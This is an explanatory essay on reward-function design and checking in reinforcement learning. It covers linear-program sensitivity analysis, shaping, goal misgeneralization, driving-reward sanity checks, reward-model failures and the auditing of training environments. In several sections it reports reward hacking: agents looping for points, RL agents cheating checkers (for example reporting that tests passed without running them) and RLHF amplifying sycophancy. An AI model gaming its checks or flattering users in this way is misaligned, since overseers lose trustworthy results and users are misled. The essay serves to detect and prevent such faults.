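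## Does a reward function behave like the objective of a linear program?

People can read a school timetable or a delivery plan before anyone acts on it, whereas an AI agent follows a policy, and what it does depends on the situations it meets. Finding the best policy for a small task with known rules is still a linear program, so analysts can test the reward function with every check that operations researchers use. Most tasks that AI developers care about are larger and less well understood, and for those the reward function differs from a linear program's objective in several ways.

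### Writing a task as a linear program

A Markov decision process is a mathematical description of a task that takes many steps. It has a set of states and, for each state, a set of actions. Taking action a in state s earns a reward r(s, a) and leads to each possible next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A reward t steps from now is multiplied by gᵗ, where g is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Post and Ye (2012), in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes*, note that g can also stand for the chance that the process continues after each step. A discount factor of 0.9 then gives a task that lasts 10 steps on average, and 0.99 gives one that lasts 100.

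Suppose a delivery robot stands outside a customer's gate. It can put the parcel in a box there, which earns 10 points and ends the task. It can also step through the gate, which earns 1 point because the designer wanted to encourage robots to approach houses. From inside, it can only step back out, which earns nothing. The robot can therefore collect 10 points now, or 1 point now and another every second step forever.

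The variables of the linear program are discounted visit counts. The count x(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t counting as gᵗ. Let d be the count for delivering, i for stepping in and b for stepping back. The problem is:

maximize 10d + i

subject to d + i = 1 + gb (outside), b = gi (inside), and d, i, b ≥ 0.

The two equations are flow-balance constraints. The robot must act in each state as often as it arrives there, after discounting, and the 1 is its start outside the gate. In general, the problem is to maximize the sum of r(s, a)x(s, a) over all states and actions, subject to one such equation for each state:

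Σₐ x(s′, a) = start(s′) + g Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)

*Efficient Global Planning in Large MDPs via Stochastic Primal-Dual Optimization* (2022) traces this formulation to a 1960 paper by Manne. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues use it in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) to study what happens when an agent optimizes a flawed reward. To turn visit counts back into a policy, an analyst divides each action's count in a state by the total count for that state.

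### What the corners and prices mean

Each corner of the feasible region corresponds to a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state. Post and Ye prove this for a version of the problem in which one copy of the agent starts in every state. With n states there are n equations, so a corner has at most n counts above zero. Every state has at least one visit, so at least one of its actions has a count above zero, and the limit of n means that each state has exactly one such action. The same limit applies to a factory with M scarce resources, which needs to make at most M products.

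The robot has two such policies. If it always delivers, d is 1, the other counts are zero, and the total is 10. If it always loops, i and the total are both 1/(1 − g²).

The shadow price of a state's equation is the value of that state, the total reward the agent can expect from there. At g = 0.9, being outside the gate is worth 10 points. Being inside is worth 9, because the robot needs one step to get back to the box.

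An action's reduced cost is the change in value if the agent takes that action once and then returns to its policy. If the robot steps through the gate once before delivering, it earns 1 point now and 10 points two steps later, discounted to 8.1. The total is 9.1, so the detour lowers the value by 0.9 points.

Degeneracy in the technical sense also carries over to reward functions. When the robot delivers at once, it never goes inside, so one more constraint binds than is needed to define the corner. At g = 0.9, the program then allows any value from 9 to 10 for being inside, and a solver might report 10. Starting a copy of the robot in every state removes the ambiguity, because every state is then visited.

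Designers can also add constraints. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a budget adds one linear inequality, which has its own shadow price. Suppose g is 0.99 and the designer limits i, the discounted number of steps through the gate, to 5. The best plan then earns about 14 points, and raising the limit by 1 would add 0.8 points. Under this plan, the robot has to choose at random, stepping through the gate about 85% of the time and delivering otherwise. The randomness follows from the limit, though it might seem odd to a reviewer who expected one fixed action in each state.

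### A loop that beats the goal

Whether the robot ever delivers depends on the discount factor:

| Discount factor g | Deliver at once | Loop forever | Gain from one detour before delivering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.3 | −0.9 |
| 0.949 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 50 | 0.8 |

The optimal policy changes where 1/(1 − g²) = 10, at g = √0.9, or about 0.949. An analyst who solved the task only at g = 0.9 would see the robot deliver its parcel and have no reason to object, even though the optimal policy at g = 0.99 never delivers anything.

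The flip is an ordinary result of sensitivity analysis. The discount factor is an uncertain input, and the plan changes abruptly when that factor passes a threshold, as the parcel plan did when the rural weight passed 4. Here the change reveals a mistake in the reward, because the designer meant the gate point as encouragement, not as something to collect for its own sake. Lowering the discount factor would hide this mistake without correcting it.

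Ranging shows how large the gate point can safely be. Delivery stays optimal for gate rewards up to 1.9 points at g = 0.9, but only up to 0.2 points at g = 0.99. A small reward on a loop is dangerous because the agent can collect it repeatedly. Post and Ye consider a process without chance, again with one copy of the agent starting in every state. They show that an action outside any loop has a count of at most n, the number of states, while an action on a loop has a count of at least 1/(1 − g), which grows without limit as g approaches 1.

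Operations researchers worked out how to find such flips long ago. *Optimum Policy Regions for Markov Processes with Discounting* starts from the problem that people often don't know the right discount factor, and gives a way to find the value at which two policies are equally good. Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg (1985), in *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems*, adapt the simplex method to cover the whole range:

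1. Start at g = 0, where the best policy takes the largest immediate reward in each state.
2. Raise g until the reduced cost of some unused action reaches zero.
3. Switch to that action, and continue until g reaches 1.

The range always splits into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy.

Testing a policy at a few discount factors is unreliable, because the policy can be optimal at two of them but not at a value in between. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) gives an example in which a policy is optimal, stops being optimal, and becomes optimal again as the discount factor increases.

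The optimal policy can keep changing even at discount factors close to 1. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, study the discount factor g above which it stops changing. They cite examples with n states in which 1/(1 − g) at this threshold is on the order of 2^(n/3). With 60 states, the threshold would be about 0.999999. These are constructed worst cases, and the threshold may be much lower in ordinary tasks, but an analyst can't assume that 0.99 is high enough.

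The rewards are also uncertain. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, describe finding all the rewards that keep a policy optimal as "essentially equivalent" to sensitivity analysis in linear programming. They warn that solvers analyse each reward separately. For example, at g = 0.9 the delivery reward alone can fall to 5.3, or the gate reward alone can rise to 1.9, before the robot starts to loop. But with 6 points for delivery and 1.5 for the gate, both within their separate ranges, looping is worth 7.9 and the robot loops. Oh and Kim's algorithm instead moves from one region of rewards to the next until it has listed every policy that could be optimal. A designer could then review the list for absurd policies.

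### Changes to a reward that make no difference

Two reward functions can look very different and still have the same optimal policies. Doubling every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, just as doubling every profit left the restaurant's menu unchanged. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies a less obvious change that also preserves the optimal policies, called potential-based shaping. Shaping means adding rewards to guide an agent while it learns.

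Careless shaping can reward an agent more for avoiding the goal than for reaching it. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on Ng and colleagues' paper, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step on its way to a goal worth 100. If the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 and a step back costs 1. The bicycle can then go back and forth forever, gaining 1 point per round trip, which eventually earns more than reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Researchers have also found unsafe shaping in published rewards for self-driving cars.

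The safe method gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this reward to every move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = gΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the designer replaces the gate point with a potential of 10 inside the gate and 0 outside. At g = 0.9, stepping in now earns 9 points, nine times the old bonus. But stepping back out one step later loses 10 points, discounted to 9, so the loop earns nothing and the robot delivers.

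This works for any potential because the terms cancel. Each move adds gΦ(s′). The next move starts from s′ and its reward is weighted by another factor of g, so it subtracts the same amount. Over a whole trajectory, only −Φ at the starting state remains, which is the same for every policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a task that ends needs a further condition, and that setting the potential to zero in every final state is enough. It also notes that single moves around a loop may earn positive shaping rewards, even though no policy can raise its total by looping.

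The linear program gives another proof. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that shaping rewards are weighted sums of the flow-balance equations. Every feasible plan satisfies those equations, so shaping adds the same constant to every plan's score.

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any change to the reward other than shaping of this form and positive rescaling may produce worse policies, unless the designer knows more about the task. With that knowledge, the designer can identify many other harmless changes. For example, cutting the original gate point from 1 to 0.5 leaves the best policy unchanged at g = 0.9.

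A check on an objective has to ignore shaping, which is hard to do by reading individual rewards. Take the original robot at g = 0.9, and suppose the designer adds a potential of 20 both outside and inside the gate. Delivering now scores −10, while stepping in scores −1 and stepping back −2. A reviewer might well object that the designer is punishing deliveries. But looping forever now scores −14.7, so delivery is still best by the same margin as before, and a reviewer who looked at the optimal policy would see that it hasn't changed.

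### When nobody can solve the task exactly

These results assume that the analyst knows how the world responds to each action. If the model is wrong, the calculated optimum may be wrong too, even when the reward is fine. A reward that is safe in one environment can also fail in another. Suppose the designer uses the potential of 10 inside the gate but stores the resulting shaping reward as a fixed 9 points for the action of stepping in. If somebody locks the gate, the robot can keep trying to step in forever and collect 9 points each time, for a total of 90. The shaping formula, applied to where the robot ends up, would have given it no points. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, under their assumptions, a reward learned from an expert's behaviour is guaranteed to carry over to changed dynamics and constraints only if it matches the expert's true reward up to a constant.

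Size is another obstacle, because the linear program needs a variable for every action in every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of facts needed to describe one. With 30 yes-or-no facts, there are about a billion states. The number of deterministic policies grows even faster. A grid with 36 squares and 4 actions in each has about 5 × 10²¹ of them, although its linear program has only 144 variables and is easy to solve. Karwowski and colleagues found that one step of their method for limiting the harm from a flawed reward was infeasible to compute exactly because there are so many policies. For large tasks, analysts have to simplify the model or search for a good policy, and either approach can miss an absurd optimum.

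Training may also stop short of the best policy. Total reward is linear in the visit counts, but training usually adjusts a policy's parameters, and the problem is not convex in those parameters. Training can therefore get stuck at a policy that every small change makes worse. The agent may also have too little experience of the alternatives. Suppose g is 0.99, the reward for opening the gate is back to 1 point, and the robot also loses 5 points the first time it opens the gate. Looping forever is worth about 45 points, but trying the gate once and then delivering is worth only 5.8, less than the 10 for delivering at once, so a robot that has learned to deliver may never discover the loop.

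The calculated optimum is then a warning about what a better optimizer would do, but this robot may behave differently. Conversely, training on a reward with a sensible optimum may still produce a bad policy. Ng and colleagues report that shaping with good potentials can substantially shorten learning, so two rewards with the same optimum may produce different agents after the same amount of training.

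Many goals are never written as reward functions. If someone tells an AI assistant to deliver a parcel without upsetting the neighbours, there is no number for an upset neighbour, so there is no shadow price or range to calculate. A developer could invent a number and solve the resulting problem, but that would test the developer's translation, not the instruction the assistant follows. People can still describe what the assistant might do and ask whether anyone would accept it.

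### Agents that learn a different goal

An agent trained on a reward that passes every check can still competently pursue a different goal in a new setting, a failure called goal misgeneralization. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes this from capability misgeneralization, in which the agent becomes incompetent. The two failures need different remedies, because a better model of how the world works should make an agent more competent, but may also help an agent that plans towards the wrong goal pursue it more effectively.

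Suppose the robot earns 10 points for putting a parcel in the right customer's box, and that box is red on every street where it trains. Going to the customer's box and going to the red box then produce the same visit counts and reward, so training can't distinguish between them. On a street where the neighbour's box is the red one, the robot may go to the wrong house. An analyst who solved for the best policy on that street would find one that goes to the right box, because the reward is correct.

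In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on Procgen, a set of game-like environments with many random variations meant to encourage generalization. The agents still failed when the researchers slightly changed the environments. More varied training reduced the problem because it helped the agents distinguish the reward from things that merely occurred alongside it.

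A few informative examples may not be enough, however. If the right box is another colour on 1 training street in 1,000, a robot that always goes to the red box still averages 9.99 points out of 10. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training only approximately maximizes average reward, and impossible when training targets minimax expected regret instead. Regret is how far an agent falls short of the best possible reward in a given environment, and this target minimizes the largest shortfall. The red-box robot would do very badly by this measure because its regret on the rare street is 10. In tests on simple grid worlds, current regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, but they did not always find the policy that the theory calls for.

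That remedy changes the agent's training but leaves the reward unchanged. To find out which goal an agent has learned, developers have to examine the agent itself, for instance by putting the red box outside the wrong house.

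## Which faults in a reward can be found before any training?

Designers can find some serious faults in a reward by adding up the scores of two or three behaviours on paper, without solving the whole task. When a neural network or a test program calculates the reward, designers can run it on examples and look at the scores.

### Eight checks for a driving reward

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose eight sanity checks and apply them to rewards from 19 publications on self-driving cars, 10 of which they studied in detail. They think failing any of the first four checks shows a fault in the reward, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

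1. Unsafe shaping: does the reward pay for a style of driving instead of results, without a safeguard such as potential-based shaping? At least 13 of the 19 rewards included shaping. One penalized changing lanes, which a driver may need to do to keep away from a pedestrian.
2. Preference ordering: when people agree that one drive is better than another, does the reward rank the two drives the same way?
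3. Indifference points: how high can the risk of a crash be before driving scores no better than staying parked?
4. Learnable loopholes: when a trained agent does something undesirable, does the reward encourage it?
5. Missing attributes: does the reward leave out something people care about, such as the comfort of passengers?
6. Redundant attributes: does the reward count the same harm twice, for example through a penalty for collisions and another for repair costs?
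7. Trial-and-error design: did the designers adjust the reward until their agent behaved well?
8. Incomplete description: did the designers write down the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a drive? Only 1 of the 10 publications did this thoroughly.

The loophole check starts from bad behaviour by a trained agent, so it comes too late to prevent the first failure. Designers can calculate the total reward for the agent's trajectory and for the same trajectory without the bad behaviour. If the trajectory with the bad behaviour scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

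Reading the reward's formula is enough to find some faults. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, list nine driving papers whose rewards leave out comfort. They also point out that rewarding speed or distance travelled rewards a car even for driving away from its destination.

### Crashing or staying parked

We can check a reward's preference ordering by scoring two outcomes and comparing the result with our own preference. Suppose a car earns 10 points per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses 30 points for a collision. A car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 30 = 20 points, while a car that stays parked scores 0. The crash gets the higher score, although almost anyone would rather leave the car parked.

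Knox and colleagues could estimate these two totals for nine of the published rewards, and seven of them gave the crash a higher total than staying parked. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a related fault that appears when an obstacle blocks the road. If the reward penalizes slow progress, a long wait can score worse than driving into the obstacle.

Raising the collision penalty from 30 points to 100 gives the halfway crash a total of −50. The reward now passes the ordering check, but it may still be far too lenient about risk. To find out, the designer looks for the point at which a gamble scores the same as a certain outcome:

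G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A)

Here G is the total reward for a drive, A is a crash, B is staying parked, C is a successful trip, and p is the chance of success. With success at 100, staying parked at 0 and a crash at −50, the equation becomes 0 = 100p − 50(1 − p), so p is one third. A car that crashed on two of every three drives would score as well as a parked one. Those three drives cover 20 kilometres in total, so the car would crash once every 10 kilometres.

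All nine published rewards failed this check, including the two that passed the ordering check. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would score better by driving than by staying parked.

The teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. Neither point could explain such a large gap. A more serious limitation is that Knox and colleagues added up rewards without discounting, whereas nearly all the papers discounted later rewards during training. The trained agents therefore maximized a somewhat different total.

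The same formula shows how large the penalty should be. If the designer would accept at most one crash per 100,000 kilometres, there must be about 10,000 successful trips for each crash. At 100 points per trip, a crash has to score about −1,000,000, which few designers would choose by intuition.

With such a large penalty, an agent that drives badly at first may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the agent improves. The small penalty is temporary, so the final reward still reflects how bad a crash is.

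Abouelazm and colleagues raise a different objection, that the checks are manual and some are hard to carry out. They say it is impractical, in a domain as complex as driving, to verify by hand that a reward never encourages undesired behaviour. They want automatic methods, perhaps starting with software that generates dangerous traffic situations. This is a fair criticism of the open-ended checks, but comparing a crash with a parked car takes only two sums and revealed a fault in seven of the nine rewards. Thinking of the right pair of drives to compare is harder.

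### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Designers usually find faults by training an agent, watching it and adjusting the reward. All eight research teams that described their reward design process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. Knox and colleagues warn that the resulting reward may suit only the algorithm and amount of training the designers used. They accept trial and error for tuning a separate shaping reward, or when an agent's behaviour teaches the designers something about what they want.

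Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested how well experts do this. They gave 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent on a small grid containing food and water. The agent's goal was to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

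The researchers then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward. For 53% of the participants, that policy failed at the task in at least one arrangement of food and water. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards worked, compared with only 47% when the food and water were in opposite corners.

One participant gave the agent 0.3 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. The best policy under this reward was to stand at the water and drink forever, because walking to the food risked becoming thirsty on the way. Most participants scored how good each situation seemed, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. The delivery robot loops through the gate because its reward contains the same mistake.

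All the participants had trained agents at least three times before submitting their rewards. Calculating the optimum therefore exposed faults they had missed while watching agents learn. This is good evidence that solving small tasks exactly helps find faults, although the study used only one simple task, and most participants were students working under time pressure.

Booth and colleagues also found that good performance is weaker evidence of a good reward than designers might think. They tested 5,196 rewards on this task with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and the two resulting rankings were almost unrelated. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy arrangements, 15 had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

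### When a learned reward is right on average

A reward model is a reward function learned from data, usually by a neural network. Designers can't check it by reading a formula, but they can test it on invented situations. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained one on a grid where an agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square. When they removed the goal from the picture, the model still gave about 1 point. It had learned to give a point whenever no goal was visible, which worked in training because the agent covered the goal when it arrived.

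This is similar to Sargent's extreme-condition tests, in which people know what the answer should be. But a strange score doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. When Michaud and colleagues added a second goal to the grid, the model's scores became badly wrong. An agent trained on them still did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. They point out that the model would fail if the grid contained an object that destroyed the goals, since it would reward the agent for going to that object.

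Low prediction error in a reward model does not ensure low regret (a small shortfall from the best behaviour) after optimization, as *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes, citing a 2025 result by Fluri and colleagues. Average error on test data, which developers often use to judge reward models, can therefore mislead.

Suppose a car can make 1,000 different drives, and the reward model scores 999 of them correctly. The best of these is worth 5 points. The model gives the last drive 10 points, though it is worth −5. The average error is only 0.015 points, but an optimizer picks the last drive, which is worth 10 points less than the best one.

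A limit on the largest error would prevent this. If the model were never wrong by more than e points, the chosen drive could be at most 2e points worse than the best one, since the model could overrate the chosen drive by e and underrate the best by e. Developers can rarely guarantee such a limit, because they can test only a tiny share of the things an agent might do.

Even a reward that points in a sensible direction may not help. In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play Connect Four. Agents rewarded only for the final result won 57.2% of their games. Agents that also received a plausible reward for individual moves won 46.7%, and those that received this extra reward with its sign reversed won only 2.8%. The extra reward clearly affected learning, but it didn't improve play. With only three training runs of each kind, the difference between the first two figures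 is weaker evidence than the drop to 2.8%.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues show how a reward model can pass the usual tests and still train a robot to do the wrong thing. They used models that score how well a robot followed an instruction, based on camera images. One of these, Robometer, uses eight images to estimate the probability that the robot succeeded. Developers tend to trust such a model if it scores successes above failures and if the robot succeeds more often after training.

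The instruction was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. At first, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of simulated attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. After training with Robometer, the success rate was 10.2 percentage points higher, but the wrong-drawer rate was also 10.9 points higher. The researchers also trained the robot with the simulator's own measurement of task completion, which raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left the wrong-drawer rate about the same.

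A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had much the same effect as Robometer. The problem also appeared on a real robot arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials after simulated training with Robometer and in 10.0% after training with the completion measure.

Robometer's overall accuracy did not reveal the fault. A common measure of accuracy is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where .5 is no better than guessing. For Robometer, this probability was .850 overall, but .539 when the only failures included were those in which the robot opened the wrong drawer.

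The overall figure is a weighted average over two kinds of failure (.17 × .539 + .83 × .914 ≈ .850). About 17% of failures were wrong-drawer cases, on which Robometer scored .539. The other 83% were mostly attempts that made little progress, on which it scored about .914. Robometer looked accurate overall because most failures were easy to recognize.

### Which behaviours will training make more common?

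Luo and colleagues explain the result with a rule that developers can apply before training. Robot training of this kind often aims both to earn a high reward and to stay close to the initial policy. The designer maximizes the average reward minus b times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the initial policy's. A small b means strong optimization, because moving away from the initial policy is penalized only slightly.

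Let p(t) be the probability that the initial policy produces trajectory t, q(t) the probability under the new policy, and r(t) the reward. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one trajectory to another can't improve the total. This means that r(t) − b ln(q(t)/p(t)) has the same value for every trajectory. Rearranging gives:

q(t) is proportional to p(t) exp(r(t)/b)

Under weak optimization b is large, and exp(r/b) is close to 1 + r/b. Now group the trajectories by outcome. If an outcome has an initial share P and a mean reward R, and the mean reward over all trajectories is M, its new share is approximately:

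P × (1 + (R − M)/b)

The outcome becomes more common if its reward, R, is greater than M, the average reward of the behaviours it can replace. This can happen even if it scores no higher than success.

Suppose the robot succeeds in 20% of attempts with a reward of 0.6, opens the wrong drawer in 10% with a reward of 0.5, and achieves nothing in 70% with a reward of 0.1. The mean reward is 0.24, so both success and the wrong drawer are above average. The exact formula gives these shares:

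| Strength of optimization | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| b = 1 | 28% | 13% | 59% |
| b = 0.25 | 55% | 19% | 26% |
| b = 0.05 | 94% | 6% | 0% |

Choosing the wrong drawer becomes more common at first, because it replaces attempts that achieve nothing. It becomes rarer again under strong optimization, because success scores even higher.

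The mean is a poor guide under strong optimization, however, because a few very high scores can outweigh the rest. Suppose half of the wrong-drawer attempts score 1 and the other half score 0, so their mean is still 0.5. At b = 0.05, the robot would open the wrong drawer more than 99% of the time. Luo and colleagues saw a milder version of this in a more restricted experiment, where wrong-drawer openings came to dominate and success fell because of strong optimization.

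### Predictions made before training

To apply the rule, Luo and colleagues run the initial policy once, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score all the attempts with the reward model. If the wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the attempts they compete with, the check predicts that training will make these failures more common. This takes between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

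Someone has to work out which attempts could replace one another. In the drawer task, opening the wrong drawer could replace any other attempt. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with a similar decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mainly replaced stacking the right cube. Stacking the decoy therefore had to be compared with successful stacks.

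The researchers made predictions for three arrangements of the cubes. In one, Robometer gave the wrong stacks a mean score of .67 and the right ones .55, so they predicted that training would produce more wrong stacks. The share of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. In the other two arrangements, they predicted no increase, and the share fell from 18% to zero.

The check's prediction was right in all nine studies. It predicted an increase in five and no increase in the other four, and the researchers made seven of these predictions before training. However, the studies cover only two tasks and mostly use one reward model, so they are far from nine independent tests.

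The same rule appears to work for language models. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive it for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers drew several ordinary answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Unlike Luo and colleagues, they tested selection among answers rather than actual training.

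The check works only if someone has already thought of the bad outcome. In the drawer task, Robometer's mean score was .61 for wrong-drawer attempts and .32 for all attempts. Someone who grouped all failures together would have found a mean of about .25, below the overall mean, and correctly predicted fewer failures, but would have missed the growth in wrong-drawer openings. The check also can't score an outcome that the initial policy never produces, even though the policy may learn to produce it during training.

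Once the check has found a problem, the reward needs to change, because weaker optimization only slows the growth in wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues changed it by taking the simulator's final scene, putting every object the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, and scoring images of the result. Opening the wrong drawer then earned little, because that drawer appeared not to have moved. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, training with this reward eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%.

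### Trying known cheats on a training environment

Many language-model agents train on tasks where a program checks their work, for example by running tests on their code. The task, the workspace and the checking program make up a training environment. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that other researchers used AI agents to look for ways to cheat in 1,968 such tasks and found them in 323.

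A checking program can reward an agent that hasn't solved the task or fail one that has. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) gives examples in which an agent earns full reward by finding a leaked answer, and others in which a correct solution earns nothing because the reference answer is wrong. An agent trained on a random sample of unfiltered tasks did clearly worse than the researchers' own model. How much harm loose tests do by themselves is less certain. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* cites a preregistered experiment in which loose tests changed later performance by only 0.20 percentage points.

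One easy test is to submit worthless work and check its score. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, with tasks in which an agent builds a prediction model. Each task has several score thresholds, from a basic standard up to a gold medal. The researchers discarded a task if its thresholds were out of order or if random predictions reached the highest one. This catches obvious faults, but a task could pass even if random predictions beat the silver threshold, and beating that threshold would earn an agent most of the reward.

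A more demanding test gives the checking program both good and bad work. *Gaia2* (2026), a set of tasks for AI assistants, starts with correct sequences of actions and changes some in ways that should alter the verdict and others in ways that shouldn't. It then tests whether the program judges each one correctly. Even so, an agent trained against an early version of the program learned to exploit a weakness in it.

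*Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) makes such tests a condition of release. Every honest solution must score 1, and every scripted cheat must score 0. The released tasks come with a total of 4 honest solutions and 40 cheats, such as reporting that tests passed without running them. Most cheats complete the task properly but add one forbidden step, so a score of 0 shows that the scoring program detected that step. Each task has two honest solutions that use different methods, which helps to show that the program doesn't reward only one approach.

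Later trials and a hostile review still exposed faults, including one that let a disguised copy of a secret password score 1. Ghosh fixed them and added new cheats to the test set. In 127 attempts at eight tasks, a strong model took no shortcut that earned a reward, but Ghosh had not trained any agent against the checking programs. Ghosh's company offers further tasks under a commercial licence, so it benefits if the method looks good.

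Large training projects now combine checks before and during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used AI agents to search for cheats over several rounds before training, and fixed the environments between rounds. Audits continued during training because an agent may discover new shortcuts as it learns. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts. *Avalon-M1* (2026) also audited its environments beforehand, but reports that "the real test came during training". By the end of the run, the project had made 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code.

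## Can people judge an agent's behaviour before it acts?

Testers can script only the cheats that somebody has thought of. Alternatively, a computer can work out what an agent might do and show it to a person, who can object before the agent acts. This has worked in small tests where bad behaviour was easy to recognize, but people often approve wrong answers and flawed plans that look reasonable.

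### Showing people imagined behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, describe a method called ReQueST. The designer starts without a reward function or a list of unsafe states. The method has five steps:

1. Record an agent acting in a training environment, and use the recordings to train a model that predicts what each action leads to.
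2. Use this world model to invent new trajectories.
3. Ask a user to label each step of these trajectories good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Train several neural networks to predict the labels. Each label has a fixed reward, and the networks' average probabilities for the three labels determine the predicted reward.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the user is satisfied with what the reward model has learned, then deploy an agent that plans with both models.

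The computer invents four kinds of trajectory for the user to label:

- Those with the highest predicted reward show what the reward model would encourage an agent to do, so the user can spot reward hacking.
- Those with the lowest predicted reward supply examples of unsafe behaviour, which may be rare in the recordings.
- Those on which the networks disagree most are likely to produce labels that change the reward model.
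- Those least like anything the user has already labelled help to cover the remaining possibilities.

Like Dantzig's menus, the highest-reward trajectories show the best solution to the current objective before anyone carries it out.

The computer finds each trajectory τ by maximizing J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where J measures how well the trajectory serves one of the four purposes, p is its probability under the world model, and λ sets how much realism counts. If λ is too low, the computer may produce impossible scenes that a user can't interpret, but raising it too far may keep the computer from ever showing the rare situations that matter most.

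The best weight depended on the task. The method worked best in a car-racing game when every imagined trajectory had to follow the world model, but it worked in a navigation task only when trajectories did not have to be realistic.

The navigation task used a square map with a goal and a trap. During training, the agent started in a corner far from the trap and rarely went near it. In the test, it started in the opposite corner and had to get around the trap. The reward model learned early on that the goal was up and to the right of the starting point, but wrongly predicted even higher rewards further in that direction. The first highest-reward examples were therefore in the far corner, beyond the goal. The user labelled them neutral, which corrected the mistake before any agent acted on it.

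By the end, the reward model recognized every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared this with two methods that asked only about trajectories an agent had produced in training. Those methods didn't learn about any unsafe states, and their agents had a 75% failure rate.

These results are less impressive than they sound, partly because the researchers had designed the task so that ordinary training would rarely reach the trap. When they tested the agents from the original starting point, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and sometimes worse. Each imagined trajectory in this task was also a single jump to a point on the map, so the user only had to say whether the point was in the goal, the trap or neither.

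More importantly, the user was a computer program that knew the true reward. The experiments show that a computer can find useful questions, but not that people can answer them.

A real user might repeatedly miss the same problem. Suppose the delivery robot throws parcels over garden gates, as the drivers in the parcel example did, and the imagined videos don't show the contents breaking. The user labels the throws good, so the next search for high-reward trajectories finds more throws, and the user approves those too.

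### A test with human raters

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried ReQueST with real people. An agent had to collect apples in a simulated 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena to provide recordings for the world model. One contractor then spent 8 hours scoring 500 short clips of imagined behaviour, drawing a curve for each to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. In a second round, one contractor spent 2 hours scoring 200 clips that the computer had made with very high or very low predicted reward.

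This training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and all of them came from contractors' mistakes while exploring. The standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. But it learned to collect all three apples, while the ReQueST agent collected two on average.

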